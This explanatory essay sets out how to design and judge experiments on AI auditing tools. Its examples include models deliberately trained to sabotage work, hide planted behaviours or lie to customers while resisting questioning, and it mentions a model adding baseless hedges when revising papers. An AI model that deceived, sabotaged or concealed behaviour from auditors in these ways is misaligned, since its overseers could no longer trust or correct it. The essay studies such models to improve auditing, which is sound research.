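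A game like this works only once with the same people, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator had ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

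### Controls, checks and limits

Anthropic audits its models before release, and a clean result is reassuring only if the audit would have caught a bad model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used an easy case as a positive control. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours.

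The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but those findings were lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. Without the notes, the team might have concluded that the agent could not recognise sabotage, when the fault was in how it combined its findings.

Those notes also served as a manipulation check, since they showed that the agent had noticed the sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues needed two such checks. They ran 50 scenarios on every model to confirm that it showed its planted behaviour more than the original model did, and they checked whether the investigator used its tools. One tool let the investigator give the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. The investigator never called this tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so a low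 score in those runs is not evidence against the tool.

A floor is the score a worthless method would get, and a ceiling is the best score that could reasonably be expected. For a probe, the floor might come from random weights and the ceiling from training on the correct answers. The ceiling matters most after a failure, because if even a fully supervised probe does badly, the information may be absent.

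*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* estimates that a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the key. Guessing would have scored 50%. Judges scored 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy, which are 80% and 56% of the way from guessing to a perfect judge's score.

A technique's floor, the score it gets when there is nothing to find, is not always obvious. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted false beliefs about baking cakes in some models and a fixation on submarines in others. One technique they tested, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activations into words. They measured its floor by checking how often it seemed to reveal a behaviour in models that did not have it. Many of its scores on models that did have the behaviour were no higher.

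### A fair rival and a range of difficulty

The method should also be compared with a baseline that has the same information and as much tuning. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases, so the tool was the only difference.

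Some of the models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, and for these, asking for a reason worked at least as well as any tool. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, the best tools, which measure how strongly each input affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. A researcher who had compared the tools only with each other, on models that explain themselves, could have credited a tool with finding something they could have learned by asking the model.

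*AuditBench* shows how much a single tool's results can depend on its set-up. The basic version of the text-continuation tool did no better than ordinary chat. The version that reached 58.0% used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the text. A team that had tested only the basic version would have reported a null result for the best tool in the study.

The test should include both easy and hard problems. The rules in *Pando* depended on between one and four of the ten facts about each case, so a reader can see whether a tool fails on every rule or only on the complicated ones. Failing on every rule suggests a bug or a bad idea, while a gradual decline as the rules get more complicated suggests a sound method with limited reach. A test with only hard problems can't distinguish these possibilities.

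### Changing the suspects in combination

An experimenter who thinks an auxiliary assumption might cause a failure can vary that assumption. If she suspects several, she should test them in every combination, which is called a factorial design. The 2023 human debate experiment changed several features at once but did not use a factorial design.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours by training models either on documents that described the behaviour or on chats that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess. Some models only imitated discreet answers, while others also learned from confessions marked as bad examples. With two options for each kind of training, the 14 behaviours gave 56 models. The table shows the average change in the investigator's success rate, compared with ordinary chat, when using tools that read the model's activations.

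| How the behaviour was planted | Imitated discreet answers | Also learned from bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Chats demonstrating it | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

The full design shows that whether these tools help or do harm depends on the test models. A team that had built only the models in the top left cell would have concluded that the tools help, and a team with only those on the right would have concluded the opposite.

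Each suspected assumption doubles the number of combinations to test, so three assumptions need eight versions of the experiment and six need 64. Few teams can run 64 versions, so most should vary only the assumptions they trust least.

### Writing down predictions and when to stop

Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, urged researchers to copy particle physicists, who state their hypotheses and work out how sensitive an experiment will be before they collect data. They also recommended registered reports, in which a journal accepts a study based on its plan and publishes it whatever the result. They cite a review of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results.

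*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) followed this advice. The researchers planted flaws in programs that predict whether patients will die or lose their independence, then tested whether a language model could find them. They time-stamped their plan and judging rules on 9 November 2026, before training any of the programs, and sealed the list of flaws that afternoon. In one program, the language model missed a reversed effect in all three attempts, although a separate audit script found it. Because the rules for counting a match already existed, the researchers could not decide afterwards to count a vague remark as a match.

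The plan should also state when data collection will end. If a team collects data in five equal batches, tests for significance after each one, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, its chance of a false success is about 14% instead of 5%. Stopping as soon as the results look disappointing raises the chance of a false failure, because a sound method can easily produce poor early results by chance.

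### What a planted flaw can stand for

Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool's failure on planted flaws is a bad sign for real audits. The hidden rules they planted were simple and their models followed them reliably, so a tool that has trouble finding them is unlikely to find subtler flaws. This argument is reasonable if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, but two later studies give reasons to doubt that.

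Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant the same behaviours in models, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often under every method. They then copied the behaviours into other models by training them on the original models' answers. An activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, led an AI investigator to the right behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the copies. The copies behaved similarly to the originals, so the difference came from how they had acquired the behaviour. The models were small and their quirks harmless, and the gap might differ for a large model with a dangerous quirk.

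Planting a flaw can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that they had become worse at ordinary conversation and their written reasoning no longer resembled the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained them to follow the same rules with less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to the test models caused some of the tool's failures in *Pando*.

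A method's failure to find one planted flaw is weak evidence about whether it can find natural flaws. If a method misses flaws planted using several training methods, in models that clearly show the flawed behaviour and are otherwise undamaged, nobody should conclude that a model is safe because the method finds no flaws in it. The method might still find natural flaws, which may leave different traces, but a supporter who expects this has to explain why natural flaws would be easier to find.

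A success is similarly limited. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an investigator, warns that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made in many different ways and never relying on the result from a single model.

### How many judgements are enough

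An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Suppose somebody wants to repeat the human debate experiment and expects the same result, 84% correct with debate and 74% with consultancy. With the usual significance threshold and a power of 80%, the number of judgements needed for each is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26) / 0.10² ≈ 256

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, and the 0.84 in the first bracket comes from the 80% power (debate's accuracy is also 0.84, by coincidence). The second bracket measures how much individual judgements vary, and 0.10 is the gap. Because the gap is squared, small effects take many more judgements to detect. Detecting 79% against 74% would take more than 1,100 of each kind.

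The 2023 experiment had 154 debates and 96 consultancies. The table shows how likely the experiment was to detect a true ten-point gain, and how a null result would have changed the beliefs of someone who had thought a ten-point gain and no gain equally likely.

| Judgements | Power | Belief in the gain after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 46% | 36% |
| 256 of each | 80% | 17% |
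| 425 of each | 95% | 5% |

The experiment found a significant difference, but if it hadn't, the failure would have been weak evidence about debate. The true power was probably somewhat lower than 46%, because some debates were about the same stories or even the same questions, and the calculation assumes they were independent. Reaching 256 of each would have taken 262 more sessions, or over 500 hours of people's time at two hours a session.

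Power calculations are most useful before an experiment. Afterwards, the result contains more information, as Mayo and Spanos (2006) explain in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*. They object that power is the same for every null result, whether the result narrowly missed significance or pointed the other way. They instead ask how often the experiment would have produced a better result than it did if the effect were real.

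The experiment with debates between copies of GPT-4 included 87 debates and 76 consultancies, which gave it only about a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point gain. But judges did two points worse with debate than with consultancy. A true ten-point gain would have produced a better result than that about 97% of the time, so this null result is good evidence against so large a gain with those debaters. It is weaker evidence against a five-point gain, which would have produced a better result about 86% of the time.

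Tests that need no human judges can often gain statistical power with little extra effort. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2% to 7.5%. When no simple formula gives a test's power, researchers can estimate it by simulating the experiment many times and counting how often it detects the effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) did this for machine translation and found that a typical test of 2,000 sentences would detect a one-point improvement in BLEU, a standard translation score, about 75% of the time.

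Researchers should report the smallest effect they could have detected, as *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) does, so that readers know what a null result rules out.

### When a quick failure is good enough

All of this takes time and money, and most new ideas do not justify it. Forde and Paganini accept that "poking around to see what happens" is appropriate while researchers are still looking for a hypothesis worth testing. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their models. They used an inexpensive check of whether a tool's output contained any useful clue, and ran the full investigator only on promising versions.

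Suppose a team has 100 days and a long list of ideas, each with a 10% chance of being sound. A full diagnostic experiment takes ten days and detects a sound idea 90% of the time. A quick test takes one day and passes 60% of sound ideas and 10% of unsound ones. If the team runs only full experiments, it can test ten ideas and can expect to find 0.9 sound ones.

The team could instead spend 40 days on quick tests of 40 ideas. About six would pass, including an average of 2.4 sound ones, and full experiments on those six would take the other 60 days. The team would expect to find about 2.2 sound ideas, more than twice as many for the same effort.

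The quick tests would also have rejected about 34 ideas, including 1.6 sound ones. Failing the quick test lowers an idea's chance of being sound from 10% to about 5%, which is a good reason to work on something else but not to announce that the idea is wrong. Readers may mistake a one-day failure for the result of a ten-day experiment, so a team that publishes one should say how little it tried.

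### Redesigning a vague plan

Suppose a team plans to "see whether method X detects deception", where X is a probe that scores each of a model's answers for dishonesty. The team would run X on honest and deceptive answers, and X might label 58% of them correctly. Nobody could say why X did so poorly.

The first difficulty is finding suitable examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false answer could be a lie or an honest mistake. The team can partly get around this by testing only whether X can recognise when a model says something it demonstrably knows to be false.

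The team teaches some models invented facts about an imaginary company, then trains them to deny those facts to customers but not to colleagues. It teaches other models the false version from the start, so that they tell customers the same falsehoods in good faith. The rest of the plan is as follows:

- **Positive control:** X also scores answers from ordinary models that a prompt has told to lie.
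- **Manipulation check:** The lying models must give the true answer to colleagues at least 90% of the time and the false one to customers just as often.
- **Floor and ceiling:** The team trains one probe on shuffled labels and another on correctly labelled lies from these models.
- **Baseline:** An AI interviewer, tuned for as long as X, questions the models and guesses which answers are lies.
- **Ladder:** Some of the lying models get further training to keep up the lie under questioning.
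- **Factorial variation:** The team uses two sizes of model and two ways of planting the lies.
- **Advance commitments:** The team writes down that X should beat the interviewer by ten points, how many answers it will collect, and which results would make it drop X.

This takes 12 trained models: four that lie, four that lie and resist questioning, and four that are honestly mistaken. The team should read the table from the top, because a problem in an early row can make the later rows meaningless.

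| Outcome | Best-supported diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The lying models do not tell colleagues the truth | The planting failed, so this was no test of X | Retrain the models |
| The supervised probe also scores near the floor | The information may be missing from these activations | Try other layers or a stronger model |
| X misses even the lies that a prompt asked for | A bug, bad settings or a basic flaw in X | Check the code, then consider dropping X |
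| X flags honest mistakes as often as lies | X detects falsehood, not deception | Change what X looks for |
| X works on the larger models only | The smaller models were too weak | Test a still larger model |
| X works with one way of planting lies only | X may be detecting traces of the training | Plant the lies in other ways |
| X works, but no better than the interviewer | X adds nothing on this task | Try models that fool the interviewer |
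| The supervised probe does well, and X finds prompted lies but no trained ones | X does not carry over from acted lies to trained ones | Drop X for this purpose |
| X beats the interviewer by ten points throughout | X works on planted lies | Look for natural cases |

Several outcomes can occur together. A thousand answers from one model all come from a single planted lie, so differences between the ways of planting will remain uncertain if the team has only a few models of each kind. Comparing X's advantage between two groups of models also takes about four times as much data as measuring its overall advantage with the same precision.

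The team can run the experiments in stages, starting with the positive control, which needs no trained models and could be done in an afternoon. If X misses lies that a model was prompted to tell and nobody can find a bug, there is little reason to train the other 12 models.

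## Wording the verdict and deciding whether to go on

Suppose the team carries out its plan for the deception probe X. X catches lies that a prompt tells a model to tell, but it does no better than guessing on the lies that eight models learned in training. The supervised probe, which learned from labelled examples of those lies, catches most of them. The team could report its result for X in several ways:

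- X did not detect the trained lies in our eight models.
- X does not detect trained lies.
- Probes do not detect deception.
- Nobody can detect deception from a model's activations.

The experiment supports only the first sentence. Changing "did" to "does" extends the claim to models that nobody tested, and changing "X" to "probes" extends it to other methods. Here the claim about probes is false, because the supervised probe detected the lies.

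### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) used "underclaiming" to describe research writing that implies the best current systems are much less capable than they are. He was writing about natural language processing, the field that builds systems for handling human language.

One of his examples is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added misleading sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on one altered version. XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 89 and 69. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited Jia and Liang's result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

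Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models. None of them studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could have analysed DeBERTa with almost the same code. Anyone reading this literature would have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones.

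Researchers can apply an argument's conclusion where its conditions do not hold, as they did with *Perceptrons*. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if meaning is a relation between language and the world outside it. But the argument does not show how well such a system will translate or answer questions, though other researchers cited it as if it did.

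Some tests also guarantee a failure. To build an adversarial test set, people write questions and keep only those that a particular model gets wrong. That model then scores zero however good it is, and similar models will also do badly.

Bowman thinks underclaiming is dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working has little reason to believe researchers who call it useless, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it is biased. People who underestimate today's systems will also be less prepared for stronger ones.

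Bowman presented underclaiming mainly as a misguided response to hype. One reader replied that academics underclaim even in fields without hype, because a weak rival makes their own method look better and because they copy citations carelessly. Bowman largely agreed, and said he had chosen the kinder explanation partly to avoid alienating the researchers he was criticising. The reader's explanation seems more likely for papers that introduce a new method. Another reader gave the example of a model of moral judgement that scored 91%, against 52% for GPT-3. With a better prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 scored about 84%.

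Bowman recommends that anyone describing a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately asks for less detail about successes, because researchers tend to repeat those with each new generation of models. They rarely repeat failures, so an old failure can stay on the record uncorrected.

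Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, looked for the same problem in 18,574 papers that tested language models on applied tasks. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. The typical paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best available on an index of capability, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. They had to estimate most of the test dates, though, and the gap was only 3.52 points among papers that reported a date. They also expected negative conclusions to come from older models more often than positive ones, but could not confirm this. Testing outdated models is evidently common, but Bowman's examples remain the main evidence that it distorts negative verdicts in particular.

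### Generic statements

A generic is a statement about a whole category without a number or qualifier, such as "probes miss lies". Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues found generics in the summaries of 89% of the 1,149 psychology articles they checked, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Talking about scientific results without overstating the findings* (2019). Generics were no more common in reports of studies with more participants, according to TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate*. Readers rated findings as more important when they were stated as generics, so researchers have an incentive to write that way.

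AI researchers have the same habit. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 studies of how people respond to explanations of AI systems. In 68.2% of them, the researchers made at least one claim about people or users in general, and the review found no evidence that studies with broader claims had larger samples. A paper was counted if it had a single broad sentence, so the figure probably overstates how many would mislead a careful reader.

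Researchers can avoid generics when they have to. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* found generics in 76.6% of the *Lancet* articles it examined, compared with 11.8% of those in *JAMA*, though both are leading medical journals. Editorial rules are a likely reason for the difference.

Language models can widen a claim further when they summarise it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. For medical articles, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human experts' to contain broad generalisations. Asking the models for accuracy made them overgeneralise more. Claude models overgeneralised least, but all ten models are now old.

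Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found a related problem in newer models, using 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra only had to judge whether anyone had studied a question, it correctly answered no for 98% of them, but only 8% of its ordinary answers plainly said that no one had. Zyskind raised this to 95% by having the model check each cited paper separately and build its answer from those checks. Someone who asks a model whether an approach has failed should have it work the same way.

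A model can also make a verdict too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, asked models to revise paragraphs so that they would hold up under peer review. In almost every paragraph that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra added qualifications that had no basis in the text. It also retracted some of the original claims. Two PhD students checked its changes against the full papers and found that most of the retractions corrected overstatements, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. A qualification belongs in a verdict if it describes a limit of the experiment.

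A claim can be narrow without sounding weak. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had people rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. Readers thought conclusions in the past tense applied to fewer people than generic ones, but found them slightly more credible. When asked how to report a result, 64% of them preferred "this study suggests" and 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time.

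### A template for the verdict

A useful verdict on a failed method has five parts. The table fills them in for X, with invented numbers.

| Part | The team's verdict on X |
|---|---|
| What we ran | In December 2026 we ran X on 8,000 answers from eight models that we had trained to lie about an imaginary company. X classified 52% correctly. Guessing would score 50%, an AI interviewer scored 63% and a supervised probe 91%. On prompted lies X scored 88%. The models were well behind the best available, and we did not design the lies to fool X. |
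| Level the claim reaches | The method, for lies that a model learned in training |
| Credence at each level | See the next table |
| Rival explanations left standing | Models may store invented facts differently from ordinary ones. Both sizes of model may have been too small. |
| What would reopen the question | A version of X that beats the interviewer by ten points on the same models, or evidence that invented facts make a poor test |

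The credences concern detecting lies that a model learned in training, without labelled examples of those lies.

| Level | Claim | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The same code succeeds if someone reruns it | 34% | 2% |
| Method | X succeeds in some implementation | 35% | 11% |
| Approach | Some method that reads activations succeeds | 50% | 32% |
| Research goal | Some technique of any kind succeeds | 80% | 73% |

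The fall from 50% to 32% was calculated earlier for a team 60% confident in its auxiliary assumptions. Careful controls could not raise that 60% much, because one assumption is that X is a good version of the idea, which the team thought only 70% likely. The figure for the research goal falls only because this approach was one way of reaching it.

Giving each level its own number, as the critics of CCS did for the method and the approach, keeps readers from applying the 11% to every method that reads activations. It also shows a supporter what she has to dispute. She can argue, for instance, that the team should have been less sure of X, but if she calls the result irrelevant to the approach, she has to explain why 50% should not have changed.

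The verdict is worth publishing even if the team gives up on X. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) note that other researchers may waste money and computing time on similar experiments if nobody reports the failures. They add that journals and conferences publish the failure of an established method more readily than that of a new one, so a team like this has to make an extra effort to publish.

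### Deciding what to do next

The 32% reflects what the team believes about the approach. To decide whether to continue, the team also needs to know how valuable success would be, what the next experiment would require and what else it could do with the time.

Suppose the team can design a better experiment and would be 95% confident in its auxiliary assumptions. If the approach is sound, the experiment then has an 86% chance of showing it (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Success would be worth 100, in whatever units the team uses, and the experiment costs 5. A lucky result for an unsound approach is worth nothing. The expected value of continuing is

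0.32 × 0.86 × 100 − 5 ≈ 22.5

If a rival project has a net value of 35, the team should switch, even though nobody has refuted the approach and it still has almost a one in three chance of being sound. Google DeepMind made this kind of choice when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Before X failed, the same experiment would have been worth 0.5 × 0.86 × 100 − 5, or 38, and the team would have been right to prefer it to the rival. Continuing beats the rival only if the approach has at least a 47% chance of being sound. What the team has already spent on X makes no difference, because neither project would recover it.

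People can agree about the evidence and still choose differently. A researcher who thinks success would be worth 150 instead of 100 values the experiment at about 36, and should continue. If she and a colleague argue about whether the approach "failed", they may miss that they disagree about how much success would be worth.

The team could also check its auxiliary assumptions before deciding. On the earlier figures, there is about a 55% chance that one of them was broken. If the check finds this, the approach's probability returns to 50%, and continuing is worth 38. Otherwise the team takes the rival project, worth 35. The average is 0.55 × 38 + 0.45 × 35, or about 36.6, which is 1.6 more than taking the rival project without checking. A perfectly reliable check is therefore worth doing if it uses resources worth less than 1.6. That might justify an afternoon of rerunning code, but not training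 another set of models.

### Why some people should stay

A choice that is right for one team may be wrong if every team makes it, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). When every scientist works on the theory that looks most likely to be true, the field has no developed alternative if that theory fails. Kitcher noticed that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit may prefer a less promising theory that fewer people are working on.

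Michael Strevens developed the point in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Science gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argued that this matches the benefit to society, which gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, even if it looks unfair to someone who finishes a week later. The rule therefore encourages scientists to spread out roughly as society would want.

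Suppose ten teams can work on approach A, which has a 60% chance of being sound, or approach B, which has a 32% chance. If an approach is sound, each team working on it has a 30% chance of success. The middle column of the table gives the chance that at least one team succeeds. The last column assumes a deadline so close that each team's chance is only 5%.

| Teams on A and B | Chance of a success | With a close deadline |
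|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 58% | 24% |
| 8 and 2 | 64% | 23% |
| 7 and 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 5 and 5 | 63% | 20% |

If there is plenty of time, the field does best with three teams on B, the doubtful approach. A tenth team on A adds very little, because if A is sound, one of the other nine will probably succeed anyway. A team that cared only about its own chance of success would still choose A, where its chance is 18%, compared with 10% on B. But if only the first team to succeed with an approach gets credit, and all the teams on it have an equal chance of being first, two teams will prefer B.

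The argument for spreading teams across approaches is weaker when time is short. If nine teams each have a 5% chance of success, a tenth still adds a lot, so the field does best with everybody on A. Alignment researchers may be in this position if they need a working method before models become too capable for people to check. An approach that would take ten years to mature is then worth little, even if it is sound.

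But the calculation gives no value to a second success, as Strevens's argument does for most discoveries. Two imperfect ways of catching a deceptive model could be much better than one if they miss different things, which is a reason to keep working on B even after A succeeds. Experience is also slow to rebuild if everyone who understands an approach has left. Even with the close deadline, moving one team from A to B lowers the chance of a success only from 24.1% to 23.4%, a small loss in exchange for having people ready if A fails early.
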